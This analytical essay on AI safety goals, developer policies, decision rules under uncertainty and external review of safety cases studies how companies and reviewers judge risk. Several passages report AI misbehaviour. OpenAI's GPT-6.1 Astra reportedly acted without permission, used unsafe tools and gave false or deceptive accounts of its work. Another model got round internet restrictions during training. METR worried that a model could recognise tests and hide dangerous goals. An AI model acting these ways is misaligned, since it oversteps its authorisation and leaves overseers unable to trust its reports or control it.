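Nobody has a comparable benchmark for a model's values, so the alignment goal was mostly a list of activities. Anthropic could complete all of them without knowing whether its models had become any safer. For example, if its check on training data finds nothing, the data may be clean or the checker may be poor, especially as Anthropic limited the goal to problems that Claude itself could detect.

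Suppose, as an invented example, that a checker examines *n* randomly chosen training examples, flags none, and would detect a fraction *d* of serious violations. With 95% confidence, the true rate of violations is then below about 3 / (*n* × *d*). If the checker examines 10,000 examples and detects 90% of violations, the limit is 0.03%. If it detects only 5%, the same clean result gives a limit of 0.6%, which is 18 times as high.

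A developer can estimate *d* by having a separate team hide known violations in the data and counting how many the checker finds. A revised goal could require the checker to find at least 90% of these violations before each major release. This would be as easy to verify as the jailbreak goal, but it would cover only the kinds of violation the team had thought of. It would also test the training data rather than the finished model, which may behave in ways that no single example in the data explains.

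### The critics and their answers

Williams and Freund object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, so it is "grading its own homework". Anthropic replies that no established organisations yet exist to review such work in full. It has since gone further than version 3.0 required by allowing the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, to request outside reviews of Risk Reports from April 2026 and requiring it to approve the reviewers. But those reviews cover risk, and the Roadmap's results still come from Anthropic alone. An outsider could fairly easily judge a goal like the jailbreak contest, since scoring the entries wouldn't require learning much about how the company trains its models.

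Mowshowitz finds the same weakness in the recommendations for the industry. They call for developers to make a "strong argument" that a model is safe, but don't settle who decides whether the argument is strong. Anthropic says that third parties should ideally decide. Mowshowitz accepts that a government with that power might abuse it, so the question remains open.

The charge of broken trust is about what people believed before 2026. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic employees had repeatedly told outsiders that the policy was binding, and people relied on this when deciding whether to support the company or work there. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, had told one critic that the conditions for a pause were very clear. He later explained that he meant the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move. Anthropic can fairly reply that it had always reserved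 the right to revise the policy and that the exception was in the text. But Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that the policy was binding.

Williams and Freund think it is better to admit that a promise will not hold than to keep it on paper, and they came to view version 3.0 more positively than they did at first. Mowshowitz also thanks Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to break the promise, but thinks others should trust its new goals less because of the change. These positions are compatible, because a company can be right to withdraw a promise even if it was wrong to let people rely on it.

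Mowshowitz also has a practical worry about losing the duty to pause. A company that must be able to stop will prepare for it, for instance in its contracts and budgets, and without that preparation a company may find that it cannot stop when it wants to. Williams and Freund were less troubled because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

Later events support both sides a little. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Amodei considered six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.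 So a company can slow down alone for a while without a policy requiring it.

But nobody could have predicted this delay from the policy, and nothing obliges Anthropic to repeat it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a similar complaint to Fortune (2026) about earlier temporary slowdowns, asking for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but that promise includes no test for when it applies. In April Mowshowitz promised to admit error publicly if Anthropic ever paused "for an extended period, in a way that is importantly costly", but did not specify how long or how costly, so that pledge is also hard to check.

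The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) asks Anthropic to restore the pause and to replace thresholds described in words with numerical ones tied to risk. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its panel of seven experts graded nine companies on evidence available by early June 2026. Anthropic received the highest grade for safety frameworks, a B−, but one panel member thought the company's retreat had undermined such frameworks across the industry.

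Anthropic replies that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and that fixed lists of safeguards for future models have proved too rigid. The dispute over the research-acceleration threshold showed that numbers alone would not be enough for the public to scrutinise a threshold. A company also has to name the measurement and the person or body who will judge it.

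### Superalignment and other dated goals

In July 2023, OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It promised a new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, and it defined success as producing evidence and arguments that would convince other researchers in machine learning and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. Both left in May 2024, ten months after the announcement, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members to other groups. Leike said that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products.

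By Karnofsky's criteria, the goal was ambitious and clearly beneficial, but nobody knew whether it was achievable. Its test of success relied on the judgement of outsiders, which most of Anthropic's goals do not. But the test could only be applied at the end, and OpenAI published no dated steps along the way. Quarterly reports on how much of the promised computing power the team had received could have given an early warning. The team's leaders left after a wider conflict over how OpenAI was run, in which Sutskever had voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, so the case does not prove that long-term goals fail.

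Other developers have mostly set dates for publishing documents. The companies that promised safety frameworks at the Seoul summit were supposed to have them ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but eight of the 20 had not published one by December 2025. xAI released a draft in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months, but took about six. Google DeepMind said in May 2024 that it aimed to implement its framework fully by early 2025. It did not define full implementation, so outsiders could not check whether it had met the goal, whereas they could see that xAI was late.

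The Future of Life Institute also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. Williams and Freund feared that other companies would treat Anthropic's change as an excuse. The institute's evidence does not show that they did, and OpenAI's framework had a clause about competitors in 2025, before Anthropic's version 3.0 existed.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

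In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that, in the company's tests, the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave false accounts of what it had done. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and reporting on its work.

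This case shows that alignment tests can make a leading company give up a planned release, but not how often they do, since a company has little reason to announce that a model only just passed. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure at the time, and might otherwise have released the model. On 20 September a different experimental model had got round restrictions on its internet access during training. A monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run, and then paused training of its most powerful models. Axios had reported an earlier pause in training after a security breach in July.

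NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes hard. This improvement involves a trade-off, because a more persistent model gets more done but may also be more likely to exceed a limit. The goal therefore needs both a maximum for unauthorised actions and a minimum for completed tasks, since measuring only unauthorised actions would favour a model that gives up early, and measuring only completed tasks would favour one that ignores its instructions.

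OpenAI has not said what threshold it used or whether it set the threshold before it saw the results. Before its next tests begin, it could publish the highest rates of unauthorised actions and false reports, and the lowest rate of completed tasks, that it will accept. If it then published the rates it found, outsiders could check its next decision.

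## Choosing a goal while the sources still disagree

A developer usually has to choose the limit it will publish while its sources still disagree about the risk. Decision theory offers several rules for such choices. The rules need different information, so a developer can exclude any that need information it doesn't have.

In an invented case, the risk from a model is either high or low. The developer can do nothing, add a safeguard, or delay the model until it has dealt with the danger. Losses are in arbitrary units and include harm to the public. Running the safeguard adds a loss of 2 and removes 90% of the harm. If the risk is high, the harm is 100 units without the safeguard and 10 with it, so the total loss with the safeguard is 12.

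| Option | Cost if risk is high | Cost if risk is low | Expected loss at 5% | Expected loss at 70% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 5 | 70 | 90 |
| Safeguard | 12 | 2 | 2.5 | 9 | 2 |
| Delay | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A developer that minimises expected loss multiplies each possible loss by its probability and adds up the results for each option. If *p* is the probability that the risk is high, the expected loss is 100*p* for doing nothing, 2 + 10*p* for the safeguard and 10 for the delay. The safeguard has the lowest expected loss when *p* is between about 2% and 80%. A sceptic who puts *p* at 5% and a pessimist who puts it at 70% can therefore both choose the safeguard without settling who is right. The developer needs only a rough probability here, but must measure every loss, including deaths and lost research, on one scale.

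The developer could estimate the probability by weighting its sources by quality. If the estimate is 5% from a trial and 70% from a survey, and the developer trusts the trial three times as much, the weighted average is 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 70%, or about 21%. This assumes that the developer can rate its sources fairly and that the sources measure the same thing. The pooling method can make a large difference, as it did for the forecasts described earlier, but here the developer would choose the safeguard with any average of 5% and 70%.

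The rule of minimising the largest regret needs no probabilities. The regret of an option is its loss minus the loss from whichever option would have been best in the same situation. Doing nothing has a regret of 90 if the risk is high, because delay would have led to a loss of only 10. The safeguard is never more than 2 worse than the best choice. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, recount the faults that the statistician L. J. Savage found in this rule. It gives a view the same weight whether one person holds it or a thousand do, participants can manipulate it by misstating their views, and it can give too much weight to remote dangers. If everyone put the chance of high risk at one in 1,000, doing nothing would have an expected loss of 0.1 and the safeguard about 2, but the rule would still favour the safeguard.

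A burden of proof sets a default and requires evidence from whoever wants to leave it. If critics must show with 95% confidence that the risk is high, the developer does nothing even when the pessimist is right about the odds, and its expected loss is then 70 instead of 9. If the developer must show with 99% confidence that the risk is low, it needs some protection even on the sceptic's view. A burden of proof makes sense when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, but someone still has to choose the standard of proof.

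The developer can also set a provisional goal and a date for reviewing it. That works if better evidence is likely to arrive by then, the harm in the meantime is tolerable and the developer can reverse its decision. Lempert and colleagues warn that decision-makers sometimes pretend to be adaptable so that they can put off a hard choice. When setting a provisional goal, the developer should therefore specify what happens if nobody carries out the review.

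### When the agreement breaks

The sceptic and the pessimist agree only if the safeguard works well enough. If it removes 80% of the harm instead of 90%, the loss with the safeguard is 22 when the risk is high, and the expected loss becomes 2 + 20*p*. That is lower than the delay's loss of 10 only when *p* is below 40%. The sceptic still prefers the safeguard, with an expected loss of 3, but the pessimist now prefers the delay, because the safeguard's expected loss is 16. The delay is now also the better choice under the regret rule, because the safeguard's largest regret is 12.

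These two people disagree about the choice when the safeguard removes less than about 89% of the harm. Just below that point, the pessimist loses very little by accepting the safeguard. At 88%, for instance, the pessimist expects a loss of 10.4 with the safeguard and 10 with the delay. Further below, the two need to settle how well the safeguard works, which testers can study much more easily than the probability of a catastrophe. The earlier calculation with sources A and B also depended on a safeguard that removed 90% of the uplift.

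### Robust decision-making

Real choices involve many more than two possible futures. Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed robust decision-making for what they call deep uncertainty. Uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely the possibilities are or how to value the outcomes. All three kinds of disagreement are common in AI safety.

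Instead of looking for the best option under one forecast, analysts use a computer to generate hundreds to millions of plausible futures and try each option in all of them. For option *j* in future *f*, judged by the values *m*, they calculate:

regret(*j*, *f*, *m*) = performance of the best option in *f* − performance of *j* in *f*

An option is robust if its regret is small across a wide range of futures and values. The analysts then use a computer to search for futures in which the option fails, and use those failures to design a better one. Unlike the strict regret rule, this method can accept an option that does badly in a few cases, provided the decision-makers know which cases they are assuming will not happen.

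Lempert and colleagues tried the method on a similarly disputed problem, how to combine economic growth with environmental protection over the 21st century. They tested 16 fixed strategies, which sped up the fall in pollution per unit of output by 0, 1, 2 or 4 percentage points a year in rich and poor countries. A moderate strategy, which added one point everywhere, did well in versions of three published scenarios but failed badly under slightly different assumptions. A crash programme did well where the moderate strategy failed, but wasted money in futures where little action was needed. Each of the 16 strategies failed badly on at least one of four measures of human welfare over a wide range of futures.

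A strategy that could change did much better. It set ten-year milestones and adjusted policy every year to reach them, as long as the cost stayed within limits. The team then asked colleagues to imagine surprises, added these to the model and tested the strategy again.

A developer that tests a goal against only two or three favourite scenarios risks the same false reassurance that the moderate strategy gave. The result is also a reason to set goals that specify an outcome and let the means change. A goal such as "keep the success rate of jailbreaks below 1%" could still apply after attackers change their methods in a way that makes "install this filter" useless.

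Robust decision-making for AI is still mostly a proposal. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends it to governments deciding which emergency abilities to build. A broad set of AI scenarios would call for far more abilities than any government could afford, so governments would favour those that help in many futures and those that protect cheaply against the worst ones. They would reconsider their choices whenever conditions reached signposts agreed in advance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly advises decision-makers to use forecasts to build scenarios instead of planning around a single date. It suggests revising plans that assume slow progress if, for example, AI substantially automates more than half of AI research, though someone would first have to define "substantially", as the dispute over Anthropic's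 acceleration threshold showed.

The method's main weakness for AI is that people disagree about which futures are plausible. Lempert and colleagues would rather include some impossible futures than leave out one that matters. But if the set includes a future in which no known safeguard can control a superhuman system, few options short of a halt will look robust. If the analysts leave that future out, critics can fairly object that they assumed some known safeguard would work. The analysis can show that the choice depends on this one future, but not how seriously to take it.

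### When evidence is worth its delay

A further study is worth paying for only if some result would change the decision. In the invented case, perfect evidence would let the developer choose the delay if the risk is high and do nothing if it is low. The expected loss would then be 10*p*, which is 2 less than the safeguard's 2 + 10*p*. For anyone whose probability of high risk is between 2% and 80%, even a perfect study is therefore worth at most 2 units, minus any loss from waiting for it.

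Evidence is worth more when no good safeguard exists. If the only options were doing nothing and delaying, perfect evidence would be worth 4.5 units to the sceptic and 3 to the pessimist. It would be worth the most, 9 units, to someone who put *p* at 10%, where the two options have the same expected loss.

The developer also has to decide whether to run the safeguard during the study. Suppose the study takes a quarter of the period that the loss estimates cover, and losses build up evenly. Running the safeguard during the study would reduce the expected loss from 1.25 to about 0.6 for the sceptic, and from 17.5 to about 2.25 for the pessimist. Both should therefore want the safeguard in place while the study runs, which is close to what Anthropic and OpenAI did with their biological safeguards in 2025.

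Real studies can be wrong. Suppose a study reports high risk 80% of the time when the risk is high and 10% of the time when it is low. Each person can use Bayes' rule to update their probability that the risk is high, then choose the goal with the lowest expected loss.

| Person | Before the study | After a "high" result | After a "low" result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 5%: safeguard | 30%: safeguard | 1.2%: do nothing |
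| Pessimist | 70%: safeguard | 95%: delay | 34%: safeguard |

The study is worth about 0.8 units to the sceptic and 0.9 to the pessimist, but any result ends their agreement. After a "low" result, only the sceptic wants to remove the safeguard, and after a "high" result, only the pessimist wants a delay. The sceptic would need three independent "high" results in a row to support a delay, and the pessimist would need four "low" ones to support removing the safeguard.

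The two could avoid this by agreeing on a rule before the study starts, such as keeping the safeguard until three independent studies in a row reach the same conclusion. Each would sometimes have to accept a decision they thought slightly wrong, in return for the other doing the same. Lempert and colleagues give the example of an environmental assessment, which may win the most support if all sides believe its result will decide whether a construction project goes ahead. The rule should specify the test, who judges it, and what happens if a study is late. If the safeguard lapses by default, anyone who dislikes it has a reason to slow the study down.

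A goal can also produce evidence. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose judging every AI policy partly by how much people will learn from it. They point out that researchers know strikingly little about how criminals and other attackers actually use AI, since incident databases rely on news reports. A duty to report incidents would reduce some harm now and better inform the next decision. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan plan regular tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers in the first round. If reviewers accepted such papers in a later round, that could serve as a signpost for work that METR's index of easily checked tasks leaves out.

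### Whether waiting for proof is neutral

People who call for "evidence-based" AI policy often want proof of harm before governments restrict anything. Their critics reply that waiting is also a decision. In the invented case, waiting for proof has twice the expected loss of the safeguard, even by the sceptic's estimate. Project Syndicate's *A Precautionary Approach to Artificial Intelligence* argued as early as 2018 that AI policy should not wait for science to catch up.

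Proof of a risk may also come only after it has caused harm. A government that demanded proof of AI-run attacks, for example, would have got it from the victims in two cases that Anthropic investigated in 2025, which Jackson and colleagues describe. Early in the year, an attacker with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent in a data extortion campaign against 17 organisations in a month. By November, Anthropic had found that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign.

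But precaution has drawbacks too, and Kapoor and Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that it needs a stronger justification than other policies. They would demand more evidence for a restriction that anticipates harm, falls on people who did not cause it, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They note that the American government once restricted the export of encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. But they concede that teenagers could bring down major websites in the early days of the internet, and that government action on security might plausibly have reduced the damage.

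The costs in the invented case give a rough guide to how much proof to ask for. Adding the safeguard is worthwhile once the chance of high risk passes about 2%, but delaying the model as well is worthwhile only above 80%. Someone who wants the safeguard therefore needs to show only that the danger is a serious possibility, while someone who wants a delay on top of a working safeguard needs much stronger evidence. A single standard of proof would be too strict for the safeguard or too lax for the delay.

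If critics have to prove that a model is dangerous, a developer that runs few tests is less likely to face restrictions than one that runs many, because critics have less evidence to use. If the developer has to prove that its model is harmless, it may be unable to do so however much it tests. Regulators could divide the burden of proof by requiring developers to produce the evidence and anyone who wants an expensive restriction to justify it.

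A programme can set some goals without settling this argument. Ziosi and colleagues separate problems on which scientists lack consensus from those where people agree on good practice but organisations have not adopted it. For the second kind, setting a deadline for adopting the practice would help a developer more than another study would.

### The case that developers are overconfident

Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, place nearly the whole burden on developers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, published the essay, but the views are those of its three authors alone. They reviewed five companies' frameworks, the latest from March 2025, and compared developing AI to walking through a minefield. Under these frameworks, companies try to avoid the mines they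 can detect, and some aim to improve detection, but the frameworks make almost no allowance for mines that nobody can detect yet.

Collman and colleagues think the wording of companies' safety promises hides the uncertainty in their risk assessments. When a company promises safeguards for models that "pose" severe risks, it can only mean models that it has assessed as posing them, and its tests can miss a danger. Collman and colleagues want each company to publish its estimate of the total risk, the reliability of its safeguards, the balance it accepts between false alarms and missed dangers, and the risk that remains. They also want it to stop if the risk exceeds the benefits. They answer the objection that such numbers would be wrong by arguing that publishing them would let other people point out the errors.

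Narayanan and Kapoor give the strongest reply. Like the critics of risk thresholds described earlier, they think such probabilities have too little basis, and they add that the costs and benefits of each policy are just as uncertain. This is a good objection when a decision depends on the exact number. It is weaker when a wide range of numbers leads to the same choice, and a published estimate would at least show whether a company's own figure falls inside that range. Anthropic's Risk Reports, which began after the essay appeared, use phrases such as "very low" where Collman and colleagues want figures.

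Collman and colleagues also argue that, against a system that is very good at finding gaps, protection against 99% of the possible routes to harm may succeed only 1% of the time. In the invented case, a safeguard that removed only 1% of the harm would cost 101 if the risk were high, which is more than doing nothing, so nobody would choose it. The sceptic would do nothing and the pessimist would delay, which would end their agreement.

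The claim is most convincing for a future AI that works against its safeguards. It is less convincing for a novice who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon and gives up when a filter blocks the answer. A developer should therefore not assume that a goal that is robust for misuse is also robust for loss of control. The demand that companies allow for dangers nobody has thought of also has no clear limit, since a critic can call any estimate too low. Collman and colleagues would probably accept this, because they expect superintelligence built with today's understanding to end in disaster.

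### The case for resilience

Kapoor and colleagues favour a broad set of defences and consider resilience the most neglected of them. Resilience is a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. RAND (2026) also recommends making resilience the central goal of AI policy, because leading experts disagree so much about where AI is heading. Better screening of synthetic DNA orders, for example, helps against a biological attack whether or not the attacker used AI. Narayanan and Kapoor count early-warning systems, whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government among the measures that help whatever happens with AI.

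They acknowledge that other measures help only if their view of AI is right. Open models and wide access strengthen defenders if AI remains controllable, but could make a superintelligence harder to contain. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course. Changing course is difficult with open models because a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. This part of the programme therefore does not meet the conditions for a provisional goal.

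The most serious objection to relying on resilience is that it is slow to build. It requires legislatures, agencies, hospitals and power companies to act, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government has done little so far. If AI progress has doubled in pace, as METR estimates for Anthropic, defences that take years to build will fall further behind. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restricting access gains a few months at most before open models catch up. But a few months may be enough to repair many of the weaknesses a new model can find, and they accept that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. A developer could combine the two approaches by restricting a model's hacking abilities for a fixed period, with a list of repairs to finish before it ends.

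Resilience also needs a definition before anyone can check it. ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (2026) collected the views of more than 50 experts, who could not agree on one. Some meant restoring data after an AI agent had deleted it, while others meant having proof for regulators or not depending on a single supplier. A government could avoid this disagreement by setting narrower goals, for example that every hospital above a certain size can restore its patient records within 24 hours of an attack. It could then test a random sample of hospitals each year.

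## Recording the disagreement

If the sceptic and the pessimist agree on a rule for settling their dispute, other people may have to apply it later. Those people will need to know what the two disagreed about, and a verdict such as "low risk" won't help them much.

A useful record includes the exact claim, the evidence on each side and the disputed inference, which is the step from evidence to claim that one side rejects. It also includes who holds each view, what result would settle the disagreement and what the company has withheld. The inference is the easiest of these to leave out because people who disagree often accept the same data. For example, METR and Anthropic had the same staff survey about Opus 4.6 but disagreed about what it could show.

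### Anthropic's format for external review

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic asks outside reviewers of its Risk Reports to write under four headings:

- **Adequacy of information:** whether the document contains enough to assess the risks.
- **Analytical rigour:** how strong the reasoning is.
- **Areas of disagreement:** which key claims the reviewer rejects, and why.
- **Recommendations:** how the company could reduce the risk further.

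The headings let a reviewer accept a conclusion while criticising the argument for it. There is no separate heading for evidence that would change the reviewer's mind, although a reviewer could include it under recommendations.

Reviewers also assess the redactions. They describe in general terms what Anthropic removed, and say whether they accept its stated reasons and whether it balanced its own interests fairly against the public's. They also say whether any removed passage is material to their disagreements with the company. This is probably the most useful part for outsiders, who learn whether they can follow the dispute from the public text alone.

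The rules on independence are strict about money and personal ties. The reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and anyone above them in the organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and those above them also may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at Anthropic. The rule on dependence is looser. Its example is teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, which would not cover a firm that earned 80% of its income from them.

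Reviewers receive the whole text, apart from anything Anthropic must remove for legal reasons, and have 30 days to comment in public. They receive it after Anthropic's chief executive has approved it, so their comments cannot influence that decision, though Anthropic hopes to complete reviews earlier in future. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has given itself the right to split a document among several reviewers by expertise. If it does, readers need to know who saw which part, because there may be no reviewer who can vouch for the overall conclusion.

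### Two reviews that agreed with the conclusion

METR used the four headings in a review in October 2025, before they were part of the policy, and again in March 2026. Both reviews were about sabotage, which Anthropic defines as autonomous actions by an AI system that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Both times, Anthropic argued that the risk was very low but not negligible, and METR agreed.

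METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's case rested on three claims: that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR accepted the first and "mostly" agreed with the other two. It doubted that Anthropic's tests would have revealed every kind of unwanted reasoning, and thought some conclusions drawn from them might be overconfident. METR still judged that these weaknesses did not amount to a significant risk, because the model's abilities were limited.

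Anthropic made four general claims about Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses the text that Anthropic supplied on 11 February. Anthropic revised the text after seeing that review, and METR wrote a second review of the revised version. For each claim, the table gives METR's verdict on the rigour of the argument, then its level of agreement with the claim.

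| Anthropic's claim | Original text | Revised text |
|---|---|---|
| Its training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals | Significant issues; mostly agree | Sufficient; agree |
| Its tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient; agree | Sufficient; agree |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests | Significant issues; uncertain | Significant issues; uncertain |
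| Limits on its hidden reasoning and planning make ambitious harm very difficult | Significant issues; agree | Significant issues; agree |
| Overall, the risk is very low but not negligible | Significant issues; agree | Significant issues; agree |

METR objected mainly that the model might have recognised the tests as tests, and that Anthropic had little evidence beyond the staff survey of the upper limit of the model's abilities. METR added that it would have been less confident in the overall conclusion if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. So METR and Anthropic reached the same conclusion partly for different reasons, which a reader who saw only the bottom row would miss.

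METR published both reviews, as it did again in May, and recommended the original to readers. Readers can therefore see what an outsider found before the company could make repairs, and what the repairs achieved. The second review lists the 2 significant and 6 minor issues it dropped. In October 2025, METR had reported only that an earlier draft had 6 significant and 17 minor issues and the final one had 3 and 9, so readers could not tell what had happened to the rest.

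METR also marked the issues that Anthropic had resolved in private. For example, it downgraded a concern about the incentives in the model's training from significant to minor after Anthropic sent it further results. Readers cannot check whether METR was right to do so, but they know that it raised the concern and that Anthropic's answer is not in the public document.

Anthropic could have vetoed the March review but did not, and the only change it obtained was to the wording of one minor point. METR disclosed that Anthropic had a veto and wants future agreements to allow only redactions. Anthropic had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so if it had used the veto, people would at least have noticed that the review was missing. The terms in Anthropic's policy are better because they forbid reviewers to reveal confidential information but otherwise leave them free to publish.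 Confidentiality rules alone can still remove a great deal from a review, as the redactions of November 2026 showed.

### Attaching an objection to a claim

METR had to work out for itself which of Anthropic's claims depended on which evidence. A safety case is supposed to make this explicit. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide one into four parts:

- **Objectives:** what must be true for the system to be safe enough. In their sketch, the chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths must be below one in 10 million a year.
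- **Arguments:** a hierarchy of claims that together imply that the system meets the objectives, such as that it lacks each of several dangerous abilities.
- **Evidence:** the test results, expert consultations and other material that support the lowest claims in the hierarchy.
- **Scope:** the system, its users and the conditions under which the case holds. The sketch allows for a year of improvements in prompting and tools, after which the developer must write a new case.

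A safety case starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. Safety engineers call anything that would weaken or invalidate a claim in the case a "defeater". Because each defeater is attached to a particular claim, a reader can follow the hierarchy of claims upwards and see which conclusions the objection would undermine if it is right.

Engineers often record defeaters badly. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers on the subject and presents a standard card. The card has fields for the claim under threat, the objection's source, assumptions and severity, any remedy, and the risk that remains after it. It also has a status, such as open, mitigated or residual, and room for disagreements between reviewers.

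One of their sample cards is about a drone that has to detect nearby aircraft. The safety case assumed that combining several sensors would make detection more reliable. But when sensors were badly calibrated, combining them could amplify their errors, and in some conditions the drone switched back and forth between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. The card records this in 15 of 100 test missions, along with a partial remedy that some aircraft cannot use, so the defeater stays open. A developer could make a similar card for METR's main objection and attach it to the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide dangerous goals from the tests, so that readers would see METR's uncertainty next to the claim.

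Some defeaters cannot be resolved. The safety case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a table of defeaters, one of which is that long use of AI agents may change how employees behave in ways nobody can foresee. The table lists this one as high and as impossible to resolve with more evidence or better arguments. That entry is valuable because it shows that someone has to decide whether to accept the risk rather than wait for a study that could not help.

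Developers can abuse the system by listing many trivial objections and leaving out a serious one, which Gohar and colleagues call "defeater hacking". A long list that the developer has answered in full may only mean that nobody looked hard. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, argued in 2024 that a failed search for problems counts as evidence only if there is reason to think the searchers were capable and motivated. One protection would be to let outsiders add objections that the developer can answer but not delete.

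### What outsiders found in Google DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. Six outsiders then spent about a day a week reviewing it for three months, and they describe the result in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). Google DeepMind argued that a model with bad goals could do severe harm only if it understood its own situation and was as good at acting covertly as the most skilled humans. Its tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short of that standard.

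The reviewers thought the test results gave moderate support to the claim that the model did badly on these tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack the tested abilities in real use. The safety case depended on the second claim.

The reviewers also looked for counter-examples to the premise about covert action. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the British economy alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 45 minutes. No one had hidden anything in either case. The CrowdStrike example is a good one, but the Knight Capital loss is below the $1 billion threshold for severe harm, which the reviewers had set themselves because Google DeepMind had not defined the term. Both cases were also accidents, so they show that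 severe harm does not require stealth, but not how often a system with bad goals could cause such harm without stealth.

Barrett and colleagues' review of Google DeepMind's safety case may be too harsh. They could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on a release or had meant it as research, and they judged it by the standards for a release. A sentence in the safety case stating its purpose would have removed the doubt.

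### The criticism from safety engineers

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out most of the method. In aviation or nuclear power, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. Engineers list the hazards, remove those they can, reduce the rest and record who accepted the remaining risk. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, and testing is one step among many. AI researchers mostly start their safety cases with a finished model and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong.

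Feakins and colleagues argue that if the methods differ this much, the use of safety cases in other industries is no reason to trust them in AI. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that even in those industries there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), published earlier the same year, offers the best reply. Traditional safety cases assume that engineers can specify what a system will do and then show that it does it. But AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. They often have no agreed correct answer to test against, and if a company builds on someone else's model, that model may change without notice. Lee and colleagues therefore want developers to rely more on statistics and comparison in their safety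 cases, and to update them continually.

This is a convincing answer to anyone who wants every behaviour traced back to a design decision. But it does not excuse developers from reporting the decisions they do make, such as which data to remove, what behaviour to reward and who may use the model inside the company. Barrett and colleagues make the same complaint about Google DeepMind's case, which covers the model but not the organisation around it. A record of those decisions would be especially useful now that models can recognise tests, because it is evidence that does not depend on how the model behaves during them.

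### Scales of confidence and agreement

A safety case covers one system, but a review of a whole field has to record disagreement among hundreds of researchers. The best-known method for doing this comes from the United Nations' climate panel, the IPCC. IPCC authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. They combine the two ratings into one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Where they can estimate a probability, they use fixed terms for it, so that "very likely" means at least 90%.

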